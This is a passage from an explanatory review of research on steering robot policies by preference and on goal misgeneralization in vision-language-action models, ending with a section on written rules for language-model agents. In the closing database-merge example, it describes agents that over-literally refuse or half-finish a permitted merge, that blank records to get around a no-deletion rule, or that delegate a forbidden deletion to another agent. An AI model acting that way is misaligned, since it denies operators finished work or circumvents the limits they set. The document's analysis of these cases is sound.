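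Fifteen people each drove the vehicle 15 times on a hillside near Beijing. Meng and colleagues tested the system on drivers it had not trained on, and the table shows the average distance between the recommended routes and the routes two of those drivers took.

| Setting | Distance from the aggressive driver's routes | Distance from the conservative driver's routes |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.17 m | 0.58 m |
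| Neutral | 0.31 m | 0.29 m |
| Conservative | 0.61 m | 0.15 m |

Swapping the settings is a good test for the same reason as inverting PACER's preferences. The number clearly changes the routes, and a wrong setting does worse than a neutral one. But each column describes one person, so the results are weak evidence about aggressive or conservative drivers in general.

The operator can use the setting to ask for more caution overall, but not for more caution about a single category such as mulch. If all five maps give mulch a cost of 0.2, its cost is 0.2 for every operator. If the maps disagree about mulch, perhaps because few of the recorded drives crossed any, the conservative setting raises its cost, much as worst-case planning does in inverse reward design. It would also raise the cost of a harmless rubber mat if the maps disagreed about it.

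### What to do and how to do it

Preferences stated in words avoid this restriction on the input, because an instruction to a vision-language-action model (VLA) can name mulch as easily as grass. The instruction may not change the robot's behavior, however, and *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure whether it does.

The benchmark has 312 tasks in simulated homes. Each task has an instruction and a room layout, and some also include a preference. The prompt has two labeled parts, one for the task, such as putting a mug on the table, and one for the preference about how to do it, such as keeping away from the stove. The policy receives the prompt with images from two cameras, one facing the scene and one on the robot's hand, and outputs the next motion.

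The 37 preferences fall into three types. Eight concern motion, such as moving faster or keeping clear of a wine bottle. Fourteen concern skills, such as picking up a mug by its handle or pushing an object instead of lifting it. The other 15 are user profiles, such as a liking for dairy products or red objects, and affect the choice of object or where it goes.

Li and colleagues score task success and preference satisfaction separately. Each run gets a satisfaction label of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, and a run that fails the task counts as 0 however well it respected the preference. The table shows the average scores for π₀.₅, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, before and after fine-tuning on demonstrations of these preferences.

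| Preference type | Success, untuned | Satisfaction, untuned | Success, fine-tuned | Satisfaction, fine-tuned | Satisfaction, fine-tuned, unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 90.0% | 85.4% | 43.4% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 85.2% | 20.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the model almost always completed motion and skill tasks but rarely did so in the requested way. Its compliance scores of 24.4% for motion and 25.0% for skills are a quarter of its success rates, 97.5% and 100%. The model would get these scores if every successful run had the lowest label above zero and none fully complied, so the 24.4% doesn't mean that a quarter of the runs complied. The other five VLAs in the test scored no higher than 28% on any type.

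User profiles lowered task success itself, because they change which object the robot has to handle. A robot that brings the wrong drink has failed, even if it carried the drink perfectly. (Li and colleagues also give an overall satisfaction of 37.9% for the untuned model. That can't be an average of the three types, since all three are lower.)

### What fine-tuning teaches

Across all three types, fine-tuning brought satisfaction to 82.5%, with task success at 85.0%. In layouts the model had not trained on, satisfaction fell to 28.4% and task success to 37.5%. Dividing satisfaction by task success gives the average label of the successful runs, which was 0.97 in familiar layouts and 0.76 in new ones. If it had stayed at 0.97, satisfaction would still have dropped to about 36%. So roughly 46 of the 54 points lost came from failing the task, and the other 8 from doing it in the wrong way.

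When Li and colleagues trained a model on demonstrations of preferences mixed with ordinary ones, it succeeded in 91.0% of tasks without a preference, compared with 52.3% when it trained on the ordinary ones first and the preferences afterward. Mixing also helped when the preference was only implied in the prompt, for example by mentioning that a mug has just come out of the microwave and its body is too hot to touch. Satisfaction on these prompts was 70.1% with mixed data and 42.6% with preference data alone. However, mixing reduced success on motion preferences from 90.0% to 66.9%. With the number of demonstrations fixed, spreading them over more layouts helped more than repeating a few layouts.

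### Combining, separating and contradicting preferences

A policy that represents each preference as a separate concept should be able to combine two that it learned one at a time. After training on single preferences, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 25.0% of tasks that combined two, and preference satisfaction was also 25.0%.

The model did worse on the reverse test, in which it trained on preference A alone and on A together with B, and was then prompted for B alone. It completed 37.5% of the tasks, with a preference satisfaction of 0%. It may have learned the pair as a single style, without learning what the words for B meant on their own. An operator who demonstrates "slowly, by the handle" may therefore not get a robot that can follow "by the handle" alone.

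Contradictory preferences mostly made the robot worse at the task. When two preferences conflicted, Li and colleagues gave credit for satisfying either one, yet the satisfaction rate was 47.8%, compared with 63.4% on the prompts from training. When a preference conflicted with the task, the robot followed the task in 33.3% of runs, followed the preference in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%, with no sign of a consistent rule for which to follow. The benchmark doesn't test whether a robot notices the conflict or asks about it.

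All of these experiments ran in simulation, with preferences the researchers chose because software could check them. The generalization tests changed the layout or the task but kept the preferences from fine-tuning. The model faced new preferences only when it was tested without fine-tuning, and it did badly. The scores also don't measure how much the preference text contributed to a motion, because that requires tests that remove or replace the instruction.

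### A scale from gentle to firm

Researchers have proposed several ways to get more control from a policy than a prompt alone provides. One is to let a language model set a dial. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, trained a robot arm on demonstrations of the same task in different styles, such as wiping a table with light or heavy pressure. One network compresses each demonstration into a single number *z*, and the policy learns to reproduce the demonstration given that number. An extra term in the training loss makes differences in *z* proportional to differences in motion:

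|*zᵢ* − *zⱼ*| ≈ *β* × *d*(*i*, *j*)

Here *d*(*i*, *j*) is the average distance between demonstrations *i* and *j* at matching moments, and *β* is a constant that training also adjusts. A halfway number should therefore give a roughly halfway style, even though people label only the two extremes.

At deployment, GPT-4o mini reads the two labels, the current value of *z* and the operator's request, and picks a new value. Its instructions are to move the value by 10–20% of the range for "slightly more" and 30–40% for "much more". If the range is 0 to 1 and the current value is 0.5, "a bit more firmly" should give a value between 0.6 and 0.7. Like SPACER's strengths, *z* expresses degree, but here the language model chooses the value.

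In simulated wiping and in folding a real T-shirt, TacStyle came closer to the target style than policies that took the words directly, unless people had labeled every style in the training data. Those policies did worst when they had labels only for the extremes. When asked several times to fold "a bit more loosely than before", TacStyle loosened the fold step by step, while the comparison policies settled at one tightness and stopped responding to the request.

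TacStyle needs no further training at deployment. Robledo and colleagues tested it on styles between those in the demonstrations, but not on new kinds of objects. A language model might well choose light pressure for an antique table that the robot had never wiped, though nobody has checked. The test requests also came from another language model, and real users' requests may be vaguer.

### Carrying labels over to a new task

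A policy that responds to preferences on one task can lose that ability when it learns another. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports this loss in a policy that had learned from labeled demonstrations to grasp objects high or low. On a new task, the policy followed the request 88% of the time and completed the task 85% of the time. After fine-tuning on new demonstrations without preference labels, it completed the task 95% of the time but followed the request only 50% of the time, which is chance for two options.

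Their method, SPT, supplies the missing labels automatically. During the first round of training, the same model learns both to follow a preference and to recognize it in a recording. A frozen copy of the recognizer then labels each new demonstration, for example as a low grasp. The policy fine-tunes on the demonstrations with these labels in the prompt.

The recognizer labeled 96.4% of new demonstrations correctly across five kinds of preference, including how high to release an object and how far to stay from an obstacle. The policy followed the requested preference in 83.8% of simulated runs, compared with 59.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, and the two methods completed about the same number of tasks. On a real robot, the policy followed 37 of 40 requests, compared with 21 for ordinary fine-tuning. In one of those tests, preferences about direct and bank shots carried over from air hockey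 to billiards.

Hong and colleagues tested new tasks and objects, so SPT can apply a preference seen in training to something that was missing from the labeled data. However, an operator needs demonstrations and more training for every new task, and the demonstrations must already show the desired behavior. The preferences also come from a fixed list with two options each. An operator can ask for a low grasp of a new object, but not for a kind of treatment that isn't on the list.

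### Choosing among the robot's own attempts

Sometimes no demonstration shows what the operator wants. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, have the robot try a task many times and let the operator select the attempts they like best. Simply retraining on the selected attempts changed little in their tests, because it mostly reinforced what the robot already did. PrefPI exaggerates the difference instead. It trains one branch of the policy on the selected attempts and another on all the successful attempts so far, then combines their outputs:

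output = ordinary + *g* × (preferred − ordinary)

With the guidance strength *g* at 1, the robot imitates the selected attempts. Rho and colleagues set it to 5. If the ordinary output were 10 and the preferred output 11, the result would be 10 + 5 × (11 − 10) = 15, beyond anything in either set. The policy applies this guidance at each step of generating a motion, so the effect on a whole movement is less direct. The robot then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

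On a real arm that moved a cube to a plate, three rounds of 50 attempts raised the cube's greatest height from 10.7 to 19.8 centimeters, enough to clear an obstacle. Success stayed above 90% in most rounds. In other simulated tests, strong steering of π₀.₅ reduced task success by 20% to 30%, and on one task with a different policy, success fell to about 30%.

The outcome depends on how varied the robot's behavior was before steering. Rho and colleagues trained two versions of a policy on lifts centered on 15 centimeters, one with a range of 5 centimeters and the other with a range of 2. After steering, the first reached about 24 centimeters with more than 85% success, and the second reached about 20 with roughly 50%.

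PrefPI retrains the policy after every round, so it is slower than a correction during operation. It can produce styles the robot had never shown, such as higher, faster or longer throws, but the experiments included no new categories of object. An operator could in principle select the attempts that stayed away from a new object. Those attempts might also share another feature, such as a wide turn to the left, and the method would exaggerate that too.

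### Removing the paths that break a preference

In *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) change the sequence of steps a trained controller follows without changing the controller itself. Their system, ReStruct, represents a task as a state machine, a diagram of stages with arrows for the permitted moves between them. Software extracts the diagram from demonstrations. For a robot that stacks two cubes, the diagram might contain one path that starts with the red cube and another that starts with the green one.

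When the operator asks for the red cube first, a vision-language model translates the request into a logical formula. Standard software then turns the formula into a second state machine that accepts only sequences with red first. ReStruct combines the two machines and keeps only the moves that both permit, which removes the path that starts with green. It then replays stored demonstrations through the combined machine, discards those that break the rule, and gives the controller example motions only from the rest.

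The replay matters because a sequence can be logically correct but physically impossible. A robot that grips a can from above, as it would to drop it in a bin, may be unable to slide it onto a shelf. Without the replay, the share of cube-stacking trials that succeeded and followed one of the test preferences fell from 98.4% to 14.1%.

On average, ReStruct completed the task in the preferred way in 70.9% of simulated trials and 92.5% of real-robot trials. The comparison with π₀.₅, which received the preference in its prompt, showed the same pattern as on LIBERO-PeRM. When the robot had to carry a teapot along a path that respected a preference about a nearby power strip, π₀.₅ delivered the teapot in 81.2% of trials but followed the preference in only 18.8%, while ReStruct did both in every trial.

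ReStruct needs no retraining for a new preference, and an operator can inspect the formula before the robot moves. This check matters because a robot given a wrong formula will reliably follow the wrong rule. Pan and colleagues tested new combinations of familiar behavior, such as putting a red can in a blue bowl after demonstrations in which the colors always matched, but they didn't test new skills. The power strip was also in the demonstrations, which included paths both near it and far from it, so ReStruct had to select among known paths. It would have no stored paths to select from for an object that wasn't in any demonstration.

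## Why policies complete the task and ignore the instruction

In the teapot test and on much of LIBERO-PeRM, π₀.₅ completed the task but not in the way it was asked to. Poor motor control would have made it fail the task too, so the cause must be the objective the policy learned.

### Skilled behavior toward the wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

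This is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead, which is usually less dangerous because a stuck agent can't do much harm.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition to any learning system. They also require that the system could have done the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning. In one example, they prompted a language model with ten sample dialogues. In each dialogue, the computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. Given "6 + 2", the model asked "What's 6?" before it answered. The samples fit the rule "ask for whatever is unknown", but they also fit "ask at least one question first".

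The designers' feedback was correct in both cases. The CoinRun agent was never rewarded for running right in itself, but "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward on every training level. When two goals agree on all the training data, the data doesn't determine which one the network learns. That depends on which goal is easier to learn and on chance, such as the network's random starting weights. Similarly, if the paved path was also the shortest one in every demonstration of "stay off the grass", a delivery robot may have learned to take the shortest path.

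### Situations that separate the goals

The obvious remedy is to train on situations where the goals require different actions. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random location in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably.

A small share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one isn't always enough to teach the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose the two goals disagree on one level in 1,000, and an agent with the wrong goal loses the whole reward of 1 there. Its average reward is only 0.001 below the best possible. Real training only approximately maximizes average reward, so it may produce this agent. If the goals disagree on nearly every level at deployment, the agent fails almost everywhere.

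Their alternative is to train the agent against an adversary that picks the levels with the most regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's own. If a simulated mouse runs to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with an ideal adversary, an agent trained this way comes close to the best possible reward under any mix of the available levels.

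Real adversaries fall short of what the proof assumes. In the cheese maze, standard training needed the goals to differ in about 10% of levels, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. But in a game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than standard training because it had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own attempts, and did so poorly. The proof also assumes that the designers can train on the levels that matter and reward the right behavior there. An unseen category breaks this assumption, because the adversary can't pick a level with mulch if the simulator has no mulch.

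An agent's preferences among unfamiliar objects are still largely predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given color and shape in mazes, with one or two goals in sequence. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, some with a color or shape it had never encountered. They gave each object a single score per agent, and the scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color, and goals from the first stage of training persisted through the second.

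The preference for shape isn't universal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and when they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. An operator can therefore expect a policy to treat a new object consistently, but has to test which of its features the policy responds to.

### When the picture gives away the task

Robot demonstrations often leave the same kind of ambiguity between the instruction and the scene. People usually collect them by repeating one task in one setting, so a cabinet in the picture nearly always means "open the cabinet". Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the consequence with an inequality. Let *v* be the image, *ℓ* the instruction and *a* the action. Then

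*I*(*ℓ*; *a* | *v*) ≤ *H*(*ℓ* | *v*)

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share once the image is known. The right side is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If ten instructions are equally likely in a scene, that uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If each scene has only one instruction, the uncertainty is zero, and the instruction adds no information about the action beyond what is in the image.

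Lian and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of vision-language-action model (VLA) with and without instructions. RoboCasa and LIBERO are simulated benchmarks for robot arms, and LIBERO has four task suites.

| Test | Success, trained on images alone | Success, trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
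| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal suite share one scene, so a policy without instructions can only guess which task to do. Its 9.8% success rate is about what guessing would achieve. In the other three LIBERO suites, each scene has one task, so the instruction is nearly redundant.

The table shows that a model could score almost as well while ignoring the instructions. It doesn't show that the model with instructions ignored them, because the models were trained separately. To score 97.4% on Goal, the policy must have used the words, but it could have treated the ten sentences as arbitrary labels.

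### Changing the words or the scene

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the test after training. They replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with random letters. The arm still fetched the dressing, with nearly the same motion. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of soup in its place, the arm took the soup.

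Nonsense instructions are a slightly unfair test, since fetching the usual object is a reasonable response to an unreadable request. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) instead kept the tabletop the same and gave π₀.₅ sensible instructions for different tasks. The model succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the 40 original LIBERO tasks and 21.4% of attempts at 59 new ones. On the new tasks, it did best when the instruction named a different object to pick up (29.3%) or a different action with a drawer (31.7%). When the instruction named a different destination, it failed all 260 attempts. Across the tasks with a different object, success ranged from 0% to 80%, and Hou and Zhao suspect that the model succeeded when the new instruction matched something in its training.

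The most revealing test, described in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), changes which color goes with which position. It uses a coffee-making task with a red object and a blue one, one above the other. The policies had practiced with both objects and both positions, but not in the pairings used in the test. The table shows how often each policy grasped the right object. Random choice would give 50%.

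| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6 model scored 100% on the spatial instructions and 5% on the color instructions. A policy that ignored the words would go to the same place for "red" and "blue", so it would get one of them right. GR00T got both wrong, so it was responding to the words. In training, "red" had appeared with downward motions, so GR00T moved down for "red" even when the red object was on top.

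Being-H0.5 tended to grasp the upper object regardless of the instruction. π₀.₅ performed close to chance and often stopped early. The researchers suspect that the word and the image prompted it to make opposing motions, which canceled out.

### What happens inside the models

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where the gripper first closed in tests of six VLAs. In one test, they swapped the positions of the named object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five models almost always closed the gripper where the named object had stood in training. The sixth, π₀.₅, usually did too, but reached the named object in its new position in 42 of 200 attempts.

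To test whether the scene or the instruction determined the motion, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, still went to the location from the scene's original task. The three models in the π family went to where the newly named object had stood in its own training scenes. The researchers call the first pattern a scene shortcut and the second an instruction shortcut.

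π₀.₅ took the instruction shortcut even though it had located the object. A network's attention measures how much it draws on each part of its input. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention that went from the bottle's name to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. In the two older π models, attention didn't follow the bottle.

The instruction can affect the motion of π₀.₅ by two routes. The words can mark the relevant part of the image, and the action module then reads the image, or the action module can read the words directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn. By their stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, where both routes lead to the same place, the model still reached the object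 in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would never reveal the conflict.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used activation patching to study π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7. They ran each model once with the correct instruction and once with an altered one, copied internal values from the first run into the second, and measured how the predicted motion changed. A faster approximation let them cover every layer. In both models, reversing a direction, such as "left" for "right", had a large effect, and so did leaving the instruction empty. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had a small effect, which in GR00T was about the same as that of using a synonym for the correct object.

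The evidence is better for GR00T than for π₀.₅, because the approximation agreed closely with full patching for GR00T (correlation 0.95) but hardly at all for π₀.₅ (0.09). Wulff and Cangelosi also compared every predicted motion with the original demonstration, so they can tell that a reversed direction changed the motion but not whether the arm would have gone the right way.

### Ignoring the words and obeying them without looking

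The same gap in the training data can produce both policies that seem to ignore instructions and policies that seem to follow them without using the image. In most LIBERO scenes, either the image or the instruction is enough to identify the task. Each object is also in roughly the same place whenever an instruction names it. A policy can therefore succeed by recalling the motion that goes with the scene, by recalling the motion that goes with the instruction, or by finding the named object in the image. As with the coin, training on these examples doesn't favor finding the object over recalling a motion. The six models probably behave differently because of their designs and earlier training.

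The best evidence that the failures are recalled behavior comes from *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which classified 381 attempts by π₀.₅ under changed instructions or scenes. In 69% of them, the arm carried out the original task, another task from training or a mixture of the two. In 27%, it did what the change required, at least approximately. Only 4% had no coherent motion.

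The policy still uses vision to guide the details of the arm's movement. When the researchers moved the target object by 10 centimeters, the arm followed it. In nine other attempts, they combined a shift with a swap of two objects. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but reached for the wrong object, which was now near the named object's old place. Someone watching the arm adjust so smoothly might conclude that the robot had understood the scene.

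Replacing the internal state that π₀.₅ computes from the image and instruction with the state from another task left the arm nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none without the replacement. The arm never completed the other task, so the state seems to select a destination but not to be enough to finish the task.

### Repairs that change the training

If policies ignore the instruction because each scene has only one task, the natural fix is to train on several tasks per scene. Hou and Zhao fine-tuned π₀.₅ on a single new task and success rose from 3.75% to 90%, which they regard as memorization. With five new tasks in the training mix, success on them rose from 0% to 28%. With sixteen, it fell from 26.2% to 6.2%, apparently because training only on new tasks erased behaviors that had sometimes worked. Adding the 40 original tasks brought it back to 27.5%,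 about where it had started.

These results may be too pessimistic, because the six-task and sixteen-task runs had the same number of training steps, so the sixteen-task run had far fewer steps per task. Fewer steps per task can't explain the drop from 90% to 28%, though, because the six-task run had more steps per task than the single-task run.

Hou and Zhao varied the instruction and kept the scene the same, which should discourage the scene shortcut. Chen and colleagues tried to discourage the instruction shortcut by pairing each demonstration with one that had the same instruction but a rearranged scene, so that the same words required a different motion. π₀.₅'s success rate on LIBERO-PRO's swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40, with the same number of demonstrations.

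The policy has to be able to see that a scene has been rearranged. At first, Chen and colleagues mirrored some scenes front to back. The new scenes looked much like the old ones but needed different motions, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring left to right or adding a shift solved the problem.

LangForce instead changes what training rewards. It trains the policy to increase the quantity

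log [ *π*(*a* | *v*, *ℓ*) / *p*(*a* | *v*) ]

where *p* is the probability of the action given the image alone and *π* is its probability given the image and the instruction. If the instruction raises the probability of a motion from 0.5 to 0.9, the quantity is ln 1.8, or about 0.59. If the instruction makes no difference, it is 0. In practice, LangForce estimates this from how well the model can predict the instruction. It raised average success on four simulated tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. However, a stronger response to words doesn't protect against the instruction shortcut, and a policy can earn this reward by tying each word to a fixed place.

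Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, address the narrower problem of policies that fail when someone rewords a familiar instruction. In one small model, VLA-Adapter, they found that the internal signal for a reworded instruction still identified the right task but had shifted enough to disrupt the action module. Substituting the signal from the original wording raised success from 60% to 96%. To fix the problem, they added a separate text encoder that processes the instruction without the image, and trained a new action module to combine the encoder's output with the camera input. This raised success on reworded instructions from 46.8% to 70.9%.

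The same repair raised π₀.₅'s success rate only from 73.6% to 75.6%. When Yin and Zhang gave the new encoder the wrong instruction, π₀.₅ still succeeded 74.0% of the time, so it was hardly using that encoder. None of these tests included a new object or task.

### Amplifying what the policy already sees

Zhang and colleagues' repair needs no training. At each step of generating a motion, their software measures how much each of the two routes contributes, then adjusts the result:

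output = ordinary + 5 × (effect through the image) − (direct effect of the words)

On LIBERO-PRO's Object suite with swapped positions, this raised the share of attempts in which π₀.₅ reached the named object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

An earlier method amplified the effect of the whole instruction without separating the routes. It lowered success on the original tasks to 87.7% and sometimes strengthened the shortcut, making the policy worse at following instructions. When a can of alphabet soup had been moved, for example, correct reaches fell from 21 of 50 to 5.

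The unmodified π₀.₅ reached a moved carton of milk in none of 50 attempts, and the adjusted version reached it in 46. Since the adjustment taught the model nothing, it must already have been able to reach the milk. This meets Shah and colleagues' requirement that the system be capable of the intended task, so goal misgeneralization describes the failure better than a lack of skill does. That conclusion doesn't extend to the barbecue sauce. The adjustment didn't help there because the model's attention didn't reliably pick out the bottle, so there was nothing useful to amplify.

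### Objects missing from the demonstrations

Nearly all of these tests pair familiar words, objects and places in new ways. The soup, the stove and the places on the table were all in the training data. A policy that can't fetch familiar soup from a new spot is unlikely to do better with an object from an unseen category, but these tests don't measure that.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test that directly in *APT*. They blame part of the problem on the module that generates motions, which usually starts from random weights and learns from data in which the words are redundant. APT first trains this module on images and motions alone, then adds the instructions and trains the whole model. They compared APT with π₀.₅ on a real robot arm, after fine-tuning both on 30 demonstrations. The task was to pick up a named object and place it in a named container.

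| What was new | π₀.₅ | APT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Object | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Object and container | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Object, container and surroundings | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

The two models differ in more than the extra stage of training, so a simulated comparison better isolates the effect of that stage. In simulation, Xu and colleagues' own model succeeded with 84% of unseen objects when its training included the separate first stage, compared with 56% when it did not.

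APT's advantage on LIBERO-PRO is less certain. For instructions that named a different object in the same scene, Xu and colleagues report averages of 33% for APT and under 1% for π₀.₅ across the three suites that Zhang and colleagues also used. Zhang and colleagues measured 30.9% for APT and 29.6% for π₀.₅. The large difference in the π₀.₅ results may come from how the benchmark passes changed instructions to the policy, which Chen and colleagues corrected before using the benchmark.

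Even the results in the table concern an easy kind of novelty. The objects were missing from the robot's demonstrations, but APT's vision-language model had probably learned common ones, such as an eggplant, from the web. The tests also required the same motion for every object, so the robot never had to treat a new kind of object differently, for example by gripping it more gently. If every demonstration uses the same grip, the words "gently" and "firmly" don't help predict the action, just as the task's name doesn't help when a scene has only one task.

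A policy that recalls motions may also respond to an unfamiliar name as if it were a familiar one. Chen and colleagues examined 45 attempts in which π₀.₅ carried out the wrong familiar task. They could identify which task it would choose in 22 of them by comparing the wording of the instructions, and in 34 by comparing the model's internal states. The match therefore depends on more than wording, but the policy could still make the mistake GIFT was designed to avoid, such as treating a toothbrush like a paintbrush.

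An operator can check for both shortcuts with four trials, much as inverting PACER's preferences exposed its prior. The operator puts two new objects side by side, asks for each in turn, then swaps them and asks again. A policy that ignores the words goes to the same side every time and gets one request right in each arrangement. A policy that ties each name to a side gets both right in one arrangement and both wrong in the other. Only a policy that finds the named object gets all four right, although the operator needs to repeat the trials a few times to rule out luck.

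## Written rules for agents and robots in unforeseen situations

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing a database. Such an agent usually responds to its instructions, unlike a robot arm that reaches for the same spot whatever the prompt. It can still behave in ways its operator doesn't want, because it eventually meets a case that the instructions don't cover, or cover only by accident.

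### Instructions and permissions

The operator puts the main instructions in the system prompt, which the model receives before any user request, and can add a longer policy document. Ordinary software enforces permission settings, so if the agent's database account isn't allowed to delete rows, a deletion fails however the model interprets its instructions.

A database permission allows or blocks a command regardless of its result. An agent whose account can't delete rows can often still overwrite every field in a row with blanks, which also loses the customer's data. If the operator removes the right to overwrite as well, the agent can no longer correct a phone number.

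Some products combine written rules with a check on each action. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users can write "Custom Rules", and a separate check that runs before the agent acts. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to the blog gu-log (2026), the operator can edit which places auto mode trusts, which kinds of action it blocks and which exceptions it allows. By default, it trusts only the code repository the agent is working in.

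All written rules leave cases open because people write them with particular situations in mind. Similarly, the engineer in the inverse reward design example thought only of dirt and grass, and so gave the robot no evidence about lava. The words of a rule can also happen to fit a case the writer never considered, which gives the agent a definite answer that may be wrong.

### A ban on deletion meets a merge

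Suppose an operator's system prompt includes the rule "do not delete customer records", and an employee asks the agent to merge duplicates. Ana Ruiz has two records, one with her past orders and the other with her current phone number and her request not to receive advertising. The usual way to merge them is to copy everything into one record and delete the other.

A literal reading of the rule can be both too strict and too loose. An agent that reads it this way won't delete the spare, so it refuses the job or leaves it half done. But the literal reading would still allow the agent to fill a record with blanks, since that isn't a deletion.

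A purposive reading starts from what the rule is for. The operator presumably wants to avoid losing information about customers, and a careful merge loses none, so the agent copies the details into one record and deletes the other. It would also refuse to blank out a record. Most operators would probably want this, but the agent is guessing at the rule's purpose. If the operator wrote the rule because auditors need the original records, the deletion defeats that purpose even though every detail survives. The robot that saw someone pack a paintbrush had to make the same kind of guess, about whether the purpose was art in general or work on paper.

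A cautious agent copies the details, hides the spare record from normal use and asks the operator for permission to delete it. If the agent has guessed wrong, someone can restore the record. This caution leaves the operator with an unfinished job and a question to answer.

One answer may not be enough, because the agent can be unsure about the facts as well as the rule. Suppose ten of 500 apparent duplicate pairs are really two people with the same name. The operator's answer settles whether merging may include deletion, but the agent could still combine the histories of those ten pairs of people. To avoid this, it could ask about pairs whose birth dates or addresses differ. Asking about all 500 would save the employee very little work.

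### What developers tell their models to do

The companies that train these models publish documents about how the models should handle such cases. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, then its adjustable rules, then the developer's instructions (here, the operator's) and then the user's. If two fixed rules conflict, the model should do nothing. OpenAI also sets defaults for common gaps, on the grounds that a model that worked everything out from general principles would be less predictable.

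In this edition, an instruction overrides any lower-ranking one that conflicts with its wording or its implied intent. The operator outranks the employee, so the employee's request to delete the spare record fails because it conflicts with the wording of the operator's instruction, and a request to blank it out fails because it conflicts with the intent. This test protects the operator from both errors of the literal reading, but it also blocks some harmless requests. It doesn't settle every case, because the agent might still conclude that the operator never meant "delete" to include merging.

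OpenAI issued a new edition on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous one and found the ranking essentially unchanged, with a longer discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions. OpenAI now warns that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases its users didn't anticipate, and that one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. The model should instead raise what the person may have overlooked, and ask or offer a safer alternative where needed. That favors hiding the spare record and asking. The new edition also bars a model from getting around a restriction by delegating, so the agent couldn't pass the deletion to another agent whose account allows it.

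The model must also treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. This matters for unforeseen cases because a model might mistake an odd request for a test. OpenAI also moved its general principle about controlling side effects from the fixed rules to the level that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though it may make little difference in practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

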